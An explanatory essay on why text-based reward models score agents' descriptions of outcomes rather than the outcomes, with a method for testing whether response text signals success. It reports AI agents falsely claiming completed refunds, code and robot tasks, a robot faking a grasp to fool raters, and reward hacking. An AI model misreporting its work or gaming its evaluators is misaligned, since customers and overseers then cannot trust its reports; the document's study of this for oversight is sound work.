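# Why text-based reward models score descriptions of outcomes rather than outcomes themselves

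## What a reward model reads and what it returns

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers usually train it to predict which of two responses a rater prefers. They then use its scores in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model so that its responses score higher. A chat assistant's response is more or less the whole product. An agent, meaning a language model that calls tools, also changes things outside the conversation, such as by canceling bookings, editing files or moving money. Part of its response is a report on what it did, and that report can be wrong.

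A customer-service agent can write the same message, "Your refund of $245 has been processed," whether or not the company's database holds the refund. If the refund is missing, the agent may never have called the refund tool, or may have called it and got an error. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses this sentence to illustrate false success, in which the system reports that the task is done but the environment shows that it is not. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight families of models on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Of these, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of the failures the agent's last message claimed a completed action. (Advani sorted the messages with text patterns, which agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a 200-run sample.) The share varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

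The outcome is what is true in the world after the system has acted, whether or not anyone reports it. In this example, it is whether the company has refunded the $245. The description is text that describes the outcome, usually written by the system that receives the score. Here it is the agent's one sentence. The record is evidence of the outcome other than the agent's own prose, such as the row in the refunds table or the refund tool's reply. Records can be wrong too (the row may exist even though the bank has rejected the transfer), but an agent cannot produce one just by writing a confident sentence.

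### From a rater's choice to a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons. A rater sees a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the classic form of this procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and, for the reward model's data, had labelers rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI removed its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into word predictions, and trained the model to output a single number instead.

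In most implementations, according to Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling*, the network processes the tokens (word pieces) of the prompt and the response as one sequence. A small linear layer then converts the network's internal state at the last token into a score, r(x, y). After training, only the tokens vary from one scoring to the next.

To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ as

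P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training looks for the network weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single comparison, with y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

Suppose a customer has asked for the $245 back. Response y₁ is the sentence about the processed refund, and y₂ reads "I can't issue this refund, so I'm transferring you to a colleague." A partly trained reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2 (invented numbers). The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick y₁ about 73% of the time. If the rater picks y₁, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater picks y₂, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with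 a gradient almost three times as large.

Scores of 6.2 and 5.2 would have given the same 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. A score of 1.2 on its own therefore has no meaning. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the responses its labelers had written averaged zero.

Training doesn't use the database directly, so whether the refund was issued can affect training only through the text or the rater's choice, which depends on what the rater knows. A rater who had looked up the account and found no refund would presumably pick y₂, the honest transfer, but one who saw only the two messages would have little reason to, since y₁ is polite, specific and exactly what the customer asked for.

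*GAUGE* (2026), a study of when automatic judges of customer-service agents go wrong, describes a case in which the rating and the outcome differed widely. A simulated customer asked an agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple, size S, v-neck, polyester. The agent got 12 of 13 tool calls right, left one pending order unchanged, and reported, "Both modifications have been completed successfully." A human panel rated the interaction 5.5 out of 7, while the benchmark's own check of the result gave it 0. The paper chose this example to illustrate the pattern, so it doesn't show how often raters miss such errors.

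Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" and described it as a proxy for what looks good to humans (quoted in Willison, 2024). Similarly, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) use the term "reward models of preference" in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* to avoid suggesting that the models represent human values accurately. The models are also far from perfect at predicting preferences. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and in a cross-validation experiment its reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy.

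The rater can also be a language model. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses, so one text-reading model was trained on the choices of another. DeepSeek queried V3 four times per pair, shuffling the order of the responses, then averaged the results and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference.

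### What goes into the input

The phrase "prompt and response" covers several quite different inputs, and anyone testing a reward model should first find out which one it gets.

The narrowest common input is the prompt and the final answer. *RewardBench*, a widely used test of reward models, uses this input. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward also reads only the summary at the end of a response, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible. Its harmlessness reward reads the reasoning as well. For the refund agent, a final-answer input consists of the customer's request and the agent's sentence about the $245. It leaves out the tool calls, their results, and any reasoning in which the agent noted an error. According to *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models for tool calls, existing reward models have typically been trained on natural-language outputs and are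 poorly suited to tool use.

The input can also include the whole conversation. One of the judging prompts in *RMB* (2024), another benchmark for reward models, requires the evaluator to consider all of it. If the customer wrote two turns earlier that a previous "processed" refund never arrived, the evaluator has a reason for doubt. But the conversation contains only what the customer and the agent said to each other, not the agent's dealings with the refund system.

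The widest of the usual inputs is the trajectory, the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of trajectory pairs because an evaluator that sees only the final response, or only the name and arguments of a tool call, can miss a fluent answer that contradicts the tool output. A trajectory includes part of the record, so in the refund example a reward model can read that the refund tool returned "error: manual approval required" just before the agent announced success, or that the agent never called the tool.

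A trajectory records only part of the outcome. It holds what the tools returned, and the state of the database after the last call may differ from that. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists "invisible state change" among the errors of judges that watch agents operate a phone. In these cases the agent completed the task, say by deleting an item from a database, but the recorded screens didn't show it, so the judge marked a success as a failure.

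Formatting removes more information. Advani wrote trajectories out as plain text for the small classifiers in his study, with a label before each user message, tool call, tool result and agent message, and cut every tool result off at 300 characters. If a refund tool returns a long account summary with the status field at the end, this cut removes the most important line. The study also gave language-model judges three versions of each run, so a verdict on the same run could be based on different text: the full trajectory, the trajectory without the agent's closing message, or the trajectory without any of the agent's prose.

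An evaluator may also fail to use a fact that is in its input. Wang and colleagues gave each evaluator two complete trajectories, including tool outputs, and asked which was better. The best evaluator averaged just under 70%, where guessing would give 50%, and accuracy fell sharply on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens. Reward models that return a single score did comparatively well when the agent had to recover from tool errors (the best reached 75%), which they attributed to the explicit error messages in the text.

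### Other sources of reward

People often use the term "reward model" loosely to include other sources of the score besides a trained reward model. A prompted language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions along with the material and writes a verdict. The template that Lambert reproduces has slots only for a user question and two answers. An answer checker is a program that compares the final answer with a known correct one, which suits a maths problem but is of little help with a refund. A state check is a program that inspects the environment after the system has acted and bases the reward on what it finds. On tau2-bench, the reward is 1 if the final state matches the task specification and 0 if it does not. A tool-using judge is a language model that can query the environment before it gives a verdict, so it could look for the refund itself.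 *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), for example, proposes taking rewards from judges with tools.

Developers now combine several kinds of reward in one system. *GLM-5* (2026) combined rule-based functions with two types of learned reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code; model-based verifiers for science and maths; a model that compares open-ended responses with a fixed reference; and a judge that marks research reports against a rubric. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a router sends each run to a rule-based check, rubric scoring or both, depending on the task. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of training, because it found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to exploit flaws in the score. A claim about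 what "the reward" responds to in one of these systems may therefore be true of only some of its components.

An "outcome reward model" (GLM-5's mixture includes one) generally means a model that reads text and predicts whether the answer in it is correct. The name can mislead, because "outcome" refers to the correct-or-incorrect labels in the model's training data. If such a model receives only the refund message, it can't see the refunds table.

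### Hidden from whom

A hidden feature is a property of the outcome that is missing from an evaluator's input. The rater and the reward model are both evaluators, and their inputs can differ, so we need to specify which of them lacks the feature. If both get only the agent's message, the missing refund is hidden from both. If the rater can also check the refunds table, the missing refund is hidden only from the reward model, which can at best learn the rater's average judgment across cases with identical text. The reverse also happens when raters judge only the closing messages and the developers later run the reward model on full trajectories. A failed tool call is then in the reward model's input, but the model can't have learned how to score it from raters' reactions to failed calls, because no rater saw one.

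Suppose a reward model was trained on ratings from people who read only a sentence about a refund. How much can a test on text show about whether the model scores the refund itself, and what would have to replace the text to settle the rest?

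## Why a score cannot depend on what the input leaves out

The $245 refund message from earlier could appear in two worlds. In world w₁ the company has made the refund, and in world w₂ it hasn't. The customer's request and the agent's sentence are the same in both, and the reward model receives only those two texts.

Write t(w) for the whole text that reaches the reward model in world w, prompt included, and r for the trained model. Then:

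1. The score in world w is r(t(w)), so the world can affect the score only by way of the text.
2. Here the texts are identical: t(w₁) = t(w₂).
3. A function gives one output for one input, so r(t(w₁)) = r(t(w₂)).

These steps apply whatever the model's size, training data or training method. A larger model computes a different function r, possibly a much better one, but step 3 still holds. A prompted judge that samples randomly may give the sentence a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next, but its chance of giving a 7 is the same in both worlds, so averaging over more runs doesn't help distinguish them.

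Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, extend the argument to the language model that learns from the reward. Their supervisor has a limited budget for checking, and some claims cost more to check than the budget allows. For such a claim the supervisor observes the same thing whether the claim is true or invented. The reward is therefore the same, and so is the expected change to the language model's weights, which means that training can't teach the model to make the claim when it is true and abstain when it isn't. Mason and Anand also show that extra judges don't help if each one reads only what the previous one passed on, since no later judge can have more information than the first. (A second judge that goes back and inspects the source falls outside their proof.)

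A reward model's weights also hold information about the world. The model may score "The capital of Australia is Canberra" above the same sentence with Sydney, even with no evidence in the prompt, because the fact appeared in its training data. The argument therefore applies only to features that vary among the cases one trained model scores. One such feature is whether a particular customer received $245 last Tuesday, which a model can't have in its weights if they were fixed in the spring.

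Scores can still be related to outcomes across many conversations, because agents often admit failure, and their text then differs from that of a success. But false claims of success are also common, both in Advani's customer-service runs and elsewhere. *RUIBench* (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex operate robots, and 82.1% of Claude Code's failed episodes and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim that the task was complete.

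### A dilemma for anyone testing the model

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a reward model values the refund itself, and has two logged conversations that match word for word, although a refund was issued in only one case. Both get the same score, say 1.2, which the tester could have predicted without running the model. The gap would be zero whether the model was trained on the choices of people who care a great deal about refunds or people who don't care at all, so it isn't evidence that the model is indifferent to them.

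The tester can instead add the line "The refunds table has no entry for this customer" to the text. The score can then change, for example by dropping to −0.8. But the feature is no longer hidden, because any rater or reward model can now read it in the text. The line also lowers the score whether or not it is true. If the tester adds it to the conversation in which the company did pay, the score drops to −0.8 there too.

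| | Text is silent about the refunds table | Text states that the table has no refund |
|---|---|---|
| Refund exists | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Refund is missing | 1.2 | −0.8 |

A text-based reward model gives the same text the same score whatever the outcome was, although its scores for different descriptions of the same outcome may differ by any amount. A vague hint about the outcome, such as "your refund should now be on its way", can affect the score only because it changes the text. The same is true of a metadata field that gives the refund status as "none", because the model receives it as tokens like everything else.

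A test with the added line is still worth running. If the score stays at 1.2 when the text states that the refund is missing, the tester has found a fault that will matter whenever the input includes such a line. But the drop of 2.0 doesn't measure a response to a hidden fact, because the added line discloses that fact.

### What better labels repair

One obvious remedy is to improve the labels. Suppose the developers have staff look up every account and label each claim with the true outcome, +1 if the company made the refund and −1 if it didn't, and suppose 80% of the claims turn out to be true. The developers then fit a text-only reward model to these labels by squared error, which is simpler to work through than the pairwise loss. The model has to give one score s to the sentence, and its expected loss is

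0.8(s − 1)² + 0.2(s + 1)².

The derivative is 2s − 1.2, so the loss is lowest at s = 0.6, the average label (0.8 − 0.2). The score is therefore 0.6 whether or not the customer got the money. The expected loss is still 0.64, and a million more labels would only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise.

Raters who read only the text would produce a different number. Suppose they think there is a 95% chance that the refund was made, and rate accordingly. Their average label is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and it would stay at 0.9 if the true share fell from 80% to 30%. The average of looked-up labels would fall to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The 80% describes one particular agent, and training the agent on the score can change it. Lookups are an important improvement because they make the score for a confident claim depend on how often such claims are true rather than on how convincing raters find them, but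 the two customers still get the same score.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the general case for raters with a partial view. In its model, a rater forms a belief about what happened from their observations, then chooses between options by expected value under that belief, following the same sigmoid formula as the Bradley-Terry model. With enough choices, standard training recovers this expected value, so the reward is wrong by the difference between it and the true value. In the refund example, the reward is 1.9 too high for the missing refund (0.9 instead of −1) and 0.1 too low for the real one.

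They also consider a rater who knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it. They point out that this is unrealistic, but the inferred and true values would then agree on average. A rater who knew that 80% of these claims are true would arrive at 0.6 without opening any accounts, so for this one sentence perfect labels do no better than a well-calibrated guess.

Lang and colleagues find that developers who know what the raters believed can only sometimes correct for the raters' partial view. In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics software and can suppress its own error messages. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the suppression, so developers can infer from the raters' choices only an average of the values they place on the two. A reward function that puts an enormous value on success with suppressed errors fits those choices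 equally well. In four small experiments, a learner that took the partial view into account found the best policy in three cases where standard training didn't, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example with human raters, in which a system learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. The failed grasp was hidden from the raters, but the post doesn't specify whether it was also hidden from the reward model.

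For such cases, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose instead working out what the raters believed they saw and treating their feedback as a judgment of that. Approval of the fake grasp would then count as evidence that people value real grasping. This requires a good model of the raters' beliefs, and the reward model would still need some input that differs between a real grasp and a fake one.

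With the pairwise loss, the looked-up labels can have no effect. Suppose the staff pair two identical refund messages in reply to the same request, and mark the one whose refund was actually paid as better. Both messages get the same score, so the predicted probability is σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, whatever the weights are. Any change of weights that raises one score raises the other equally, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

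Comparisons with other texts do affect the claim's score. Suppose the staff prefer the claim to an honest "I can't issue this refund" whenever the claim is true, and prefer the honest message whenever the claim is false. The claim is true 80% of the time, so it wins 80% of these comparisons, and the fitted gap between the two scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. This gap again depends only on how often the claim is true, so an agent that falsely reports a refund gets the same reward as one that issued it.

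### Inferring what the text does not state

In many cases, a knowledgeable reward model can infer an outcome that the text doesn't state, but only if the text contains signs of that outcome, meaning anything that predicts it better than chance. An experienced supervisor can doubt a refund message without opening the database, and a large reward model has trained on more text than any supervisor could read. It may have learned that refunds on non-refundable fares rarely go through, or that agents that really called the refund tool tend to mention the payment method. This kind of inference is a large part of why text-only reward models are useful.

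Suppose half of the refund claims add the words "to your original payment method", and 95% of these are true. Of the claims without those words, 65% are true, so the overall share of true claims is still 80%. A model that uses the extra words scores the claims that contain them 0.9 and the others 0.3, which lowers the expected loss from 0.64 to 0.55. But one in twenty of the claims with the extra words is false, and the model scores those 0.9 too.

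More signs divide the cases more finely. For squared error, the best possible score for a text t is the average label over all the cases that could have produced it:

s(t) = P(refund made | t) − P(refund not made | t).

Knowledge brings a model's score closer to this average, but no model can do better than the average from the same input. If the text shows which outcome occurred, s(t) is 1 or −1. If both worlds could have produced the text, s(t) lies between −1 and 1 and is the same for both.

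How much a set of texts reveals has to be measured for each task, but the evidence suggests that real texts often reveal a little. Mason and Anand put 200 questions to four language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half had verifiable answers, and half asked about things such as invented people and fictional diseases. They report results as AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Response length alone reached 0.63, because fabrications tended to be wordier, and no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. Their data as a whole therefore don't match the identical observations in their proof, which are a limiting case.

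A measure of how uncertain each model was about its next word did better, at 0.757. It was misleading for citations, because the models were more certain when they invented references than when they gave real ones. This measure is not part of the text, so passing it to the evaluator changes the input, and the result is consistent with the argument.

Signs can also mislead. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that evaluate computer-use agents, describes a failed run whose record reads like that of a completed task, and several judges accepted it. In such a case, a better grasp of what success usually looks like could make the error worse, so more evidence would be the safer remedy. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge that saw only the final frames the agent had already received recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false completion claims and 80.9% of Codex's. An evaluator that read only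 the closing claim would not have seen those frames.

### A learned reward without the food

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested what happens when the labels are correct but the reward model's input is incomplete. The study is old for the field and uses simulated robots, with numbers instead of text as inputs, but it separates the effect of the input from the effect of the labels. In one task, a robot arm has to feed a person with a spoon that carries pieces of food. The true reward is a known formula that accounts for the food that lands in the mouth and on the floor, the distance from spoon to mouth, the size of the arm's actions, and comfort factors such as the force on the person.

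To get attempts of varying quality, the researchers took a policy that already fed the person well and replaced anything from none to all of its actions with random ones. They used the true reward, not human judgment, to label which of two attempts was better, so the labels reflected everything in the true reward, including the food. A small neural network learned a reward from these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the researchers trained a new robot policy on the learned reward for a million steps. They did this once with all the relevant variables in the network's input and once with some of them, including the food, left out. As a control, they trained a policy on the true reward but gave the policy only the incomplete input.

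| Source of the reward | View of the relevant variables | Feeding success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | Complete | 0.973 |
| Learned from comparisons | Incomplete | 0.040 |
| True formula | Incomplete for the robot's policy, complete for the formula | 0.990 |

The control shows that a robot can do the task without observing the food, as long as its reward depends on the food. The drop to 4% therefore happened because the reward model's input left out the food. Better labels couldn't have prevented it, because the labels already came from the true reward.

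Tien and colleagues measured how strongly the learned reward responded to each input. Without the food variables, it put more weight on one of the arm's joint angles and two components of its action. They say these inputs do not affect the true reward, although their formula does penalize the overall size of the action. The network had to use the remaining variables to predict labels that depended on food. Certain postures and movements presumably correlated with keeping food on the spoon in the training data, so the network could use them to predict the labels. The learned reward also put more weight on part of the distance between spoon and mouth. The robot trained with this reward brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food.

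The identical-input argument implies only that the learned reward can't distinguish a full spoon from an empty one when every variable in its input is the same, which doesn't by itself predict a result this bad. Optimization made the result worse by taking the robot into situations where the signs were no longer reliable. Tien and colleagues estimated the divergence between the robot's behavior in training and the behavior in the comparison data at 45.7 with the incomplete input and 4.7 with the complete one.

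A model may not learn to use a feature even when the input includes it. In one experiment, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The reward model received all the variables it needed and picked the better of two unseen attempts 92.8% of the time. Yet the policy trained on it succeeded in only 1.3% of attempts, while a policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 97%. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added one variable indicating whether the robot had scratched.

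Robotic reward models now work from video and written instructions, and what the camera shows limits them in a similar way. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators on the same moments of real robot runs, filmed by a camera that showed enough to judge the task and by one that showed less. Nearly every evaluator was less accurate with the poorer view. On a measure that weights detecting progress and detecting setbacks equally, the specialized model RynnValue-8B fell from 0.570 to 0.441, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 0.559 to 0.491. Most of the poorer views still showed part of the evidence, which may be why the drops weren't larger.

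Larger versions of a model scored much like smaller ones, and extra cameras helped more than extra size. For the five evaluators with a separate input for each camera, a poor view plus two others gave better results than the good view alone. None of the evaluators could report that it had too little evidence. When the view showed nothing of the task, most of those that compared two images at a time still reported progress.

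## Checking whether the text carries any sign of the outcome

Before comparing a reward model's scores, a tester should check how much the input text reveals about the chosen feature. If the text reveals nothing, the score can't depend on the feature, and no further test is needed. Otherwise, the tester can check whether the reward model uses that information.

### What the text can reveal

Sometimes the text is itself the outcome. Whether a poem is in iambic pentameter depends only on its words, so a reward model that scores the metre is scoring the outcome rather than a description of it. The same is true of much else that people ask chat assistants to write, such as a summary in under 100 words. The model may still misread the metre, but better training can correct that. This exception covers particular features of a text, not whole tasks. For example, a reward model can check the metre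 of a wedding poem from the text, but not whether the guests laughed.

In other cases the text states the feature, as when it includes "I couldn't issue the refund" or when a trajectory contains an error message from the refund tool. Statements can be false, but admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents and then reported on their work. The researchers compared the reports with the record of what the builders had done and found nine that contradicted it, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record.

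A reader may be able to infer a feature of the outcome that the text doesn't state. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes an agent that had to switch off an automatic reply. The agent passed the setting as the string "False" instead of the logical value False. The software treats any non-empty string as true, so the reply stayed on. The call returned no error, and the agent reported success, citing a field value and a timestamp as evidence. A reader who knows how the software treats strings can infer the failure from the quotation marks in the tool call.

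Finally, the text may carry no sign of the feature, as with the two identical refund messages. Sometimes the evidence appears only after the text is scored. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a coding agent confirmed that 10 of 10 tasks were in place, and the developer then got an error because the database lacked a column. An evaluator that scores the confirmation when the agent sends it can't see this error, which appears only in the developer's next message.

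The same feature can fall into different classes depending on the evaluator's input. Six of the contradicted reports in *AgentSWE* came from tasks in which the agent built something new, and in four of those the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program worked on both development cases, although the delivered file differed from every version it had run. An evaluator can detect this by comparing versions in the trajectory, but not from the final report alone.

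The tester should therefore classify the feature twice, once for the rater's input and once for the reward model's. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had people choose between two programs after running both. In one example, two versions of a gallery website looked equally reasonable as source code, but only one displayed a working grid of pictures. The raters saw the grid, while an evaluator that reads the code has to infer it. The researchers also tested language models as judges on about 4,700 of these conversations, and most agreed with the raters more often when they were also given the results of running the code.

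### A procedure for measuring the sign

People can usually tell by reading whether a text states a feature. They are less good at telling a weak sign from none, because the sign may be a slight difference in wording spread over hundreds of responses. A simple classifier can search for it:

1. Collect several hundred responses from the system under test, and save the exact text that the reward model receives, after any truncation.
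2. Label each response with its outcome, using an independent check such as a query to the refunds table. The label must not depend on the response's wording.
3. Divide the responses into a training set and a test set so that no task appears in both.
4. Train the classifier on the training set to predict the outcome from the text.
5. On the test set, compute the AUROC of the classifier's predictions and the AUROC of the reward model's own scores.

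A common choice of classifier counts the words and pairs of adjacent words in each text, gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection (a scheme called TF-IDF), and feeds the weighted counts x₁, x₂, … into a logistic regression:

P(refund made | t) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …).

Training determines b and the weights w. A large positive weight on "original payment method" would mean that claims containing this phrase tend to be true.

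The invented refund claims from earlier show what AUROC measures. Half of them contain the words "to your original payment method", and 95% of those are true, compared with 65% of the rest. So about 59% of the true claims contain the words, but only 12.5% of the false ones do. If we draw one true claim and one false claim at random, only the true one has the words in 52% of draws, and only the false one has them in 5%. The other 43% are ties, which count as half. The phrase's AUROC is therefore 0.52 + 0.43/2, or about 0.73.

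The training and test sets should contain different tasks, because a classifier can memorize the tasks it was trained on. If every attempt to refund a certain order fails, the order number predicts failure, and the classifier can seem to have found a sign in the agent's writing. Even on new tasks, the prompt can indicate how hard the task is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.657. The tester should therefore train a second classifier on the prompt alone, and attribute to the response only the first classifier's improvement over the second.

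Reward models are trained by comparing responses to the same prompt, so when a response to one request scores 1.2 and a response to another scores 0.8, the difference may reflect the requests more than the responses. If the sample includes successes and failures for the same prompt, the tester can compute both AUROCs using only pairs of a success and a failure that share a prompt, which removes this problem and the effect of difficulty.

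Developers already measure some reward models in a similar way. *SWE-RM* (2025) presents a reward model that judges software fixes without running them. The paper argues that picking the best of several candidates isn't a sufficient test, so it also measures how well the scores separate correct fixes from incorrect ones and whether the predicted chances of success match the actual rates.

### Reading the two numbers

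| Classifier's AUROC | Reward model's AUROC | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | No sign found |
| Well above 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Sign present but unused |
| Well above 0.5 | Well above 0.5 | Sign present and used |

If the classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.73 on the refund claims and the reward model reaches 0.51, the text held usable evidence that the reward model almost entirely missed. Better training might then help without any change to the input. If both stay near 0.5, the developers probably need to add part of the record to the input. If the reward model beats the classifier, the text carried a sign of the outcome that the classifier was too crude to detect. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the reward model tends to score false claims above true ones.

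The classifier's result alone doesn't show what the reward model does. A similar question came up in research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers that read only one of the two sentences did surprisingly well, which suggested that models trained on both might be ignoring the other one. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this by editing the supposedly ignored text. The full models handled most of the edited cases correctly, so they weren't limited to the one-sentence shortcut even though it was available.

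The classifier and the reward model can both have high AUROCs while responding to different signs in the text. For instance, the reward model may respond to tone and the classifier to the payment method. According to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), evaluators that judge code without running it are sometimes sensitive to style rather than to whether the code works. To find out which sign matters, the tester has to change one at a time.

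A classifier's failure to find a sign of the outcome is weak evidence that no sign exists. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of an encrypted message, which still contains the writer's sentiment although a linear classifier can't extract it. A classifier can also miss a sign that depends on text it doesn't receive. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) examined language inference examples that classifiers reading only one of the two sentences had gotten wrong. Adding a single word from the other sentence was enough to solve 15% of them. Similarly, a classifier that reads only the agent's reply about a refund could miss a sign that depends on what the customer asked for.

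Even if the text carries no sign of the outcome, a sample of 100 successes and 100 failures will give an AUROC below 0.42 or above 0.58 about one time in twenty, by chance. A tester who gets 0.54 from such a sample therefore can't rule out a weak sign. Testers should report the number of cases and the kind of classifier along with the AUROC.

A positive result applies to the system that wrote the sampled texts. *CoRA* (2026), a study of training methods for reasoning, used the wording of a model's reasoning to predict whether its answer was correct. On mathematics questions, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 was 0.592 after a standard training method and 0.741 after the study's own. On medical and science questions, many scores were between 0.50 and 0.60.

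The same progress tag is better evidence of a task's state from one model than from another. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents on tau2-bench end each message with a tag for the stage of the task, then checked the tags by replaying the conversation in a fresh environment. In the middle of telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage less than 12% of the time, and some of their wrong tags said "completed". GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task checkpoint, once the researchers had removed some formatting that their parser rejected. After completion, it was right only 48% of the time because it kept naming earlier stages.

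Context can also change the sign of the outcome in the text. In a separate set of scripted tasks, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of checkpoints with a false claim of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the tasks were just as unfinished as before.

### What the false-success study measured

Advani's study of false success follows much of this procedure, but it compares its classifiers with prompted language-model judges rather than with a trained reward model. It uses two benchmarks, which measure different things.

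The 9,876 tau2-bench runs came from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by the agent's last message. He counted a failure as a false success if the message had a completion phrase ("successfully", "has been processed") and no failure phrase ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human"), and as an honest failure if it had a failure phrase and no completion phrase. Messages with both or neither were ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

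| tau2-bench domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer also has tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) calls this dual control, because the agent and the customer both act on the same environment. A customer who can check a phone's connection can presumably reply that it still doesn't work, which makes it harder for the conversation to end on a false claim. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since there is only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and it also differs from the others in other ways. The completion phrases mention refunds, orders and reservations, so they may fit telecom less well. But even if every ambiguous telecom case were a false success, the share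 of false successes would be only 21%, less than half the share in airline or retail.

In the other benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a status field, and unit tests check the apps' databases. Advani kept only the two agent designs that ever write "fail", and only their failed runs with a status. In 1,425 of those 1,879 runs (75.8%), the agent claimed success. This figure doesn't apply to all AppWorld failures, because it excludes runs that ended without a status and designs that always claim success when they finish.

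In Advani's totals, as in *AgentSWE*, the status field was much more reliable when it reported failure than when it reported success. The two designs produced 454 "fail" statuses, the same as the number of honest failures, so every admission was apparently correct. They also produced 2,014 "success" statuses, about 71% of which were false.

| | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Groups to tell apart | False success and true success | False success and honest failure |
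| Classifier's input | Text of the run or of its last message | Names of the API calls |
| Classifier's AUROC on new tasks | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Best judge's AUROC | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The classifiers in the table combine TF-IDF features with decision trees. On tau2-bench, plain logistic regression did slightly better (0.85), and a neural model with 184 million parameters did no better than the trees (0.83). The trees scored 0.94 when the same tasks could appear in both training and test data, so memorizing tasks would have inflated the result. The sign in the text is useful, but it isn't enough to judge a single run. When the tree-based classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of the flagged runs were false alarms.

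On tau2-bench, Advani tested five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each received five versions of the prompt, including one with a checklist and one without the agent's last message. The best AUROC was 0.640, from Sonnet without the last message. Three judges also received the task specification with the list of expected actions, which barely helped. The judges mostly failed to use the sign of the outcome that the classifiers found in the text, but the comparison favors the classifiers because they were trained on labeled runs from the same benchmark, while the judges had no examples. None of the five judges is a current frontier model.

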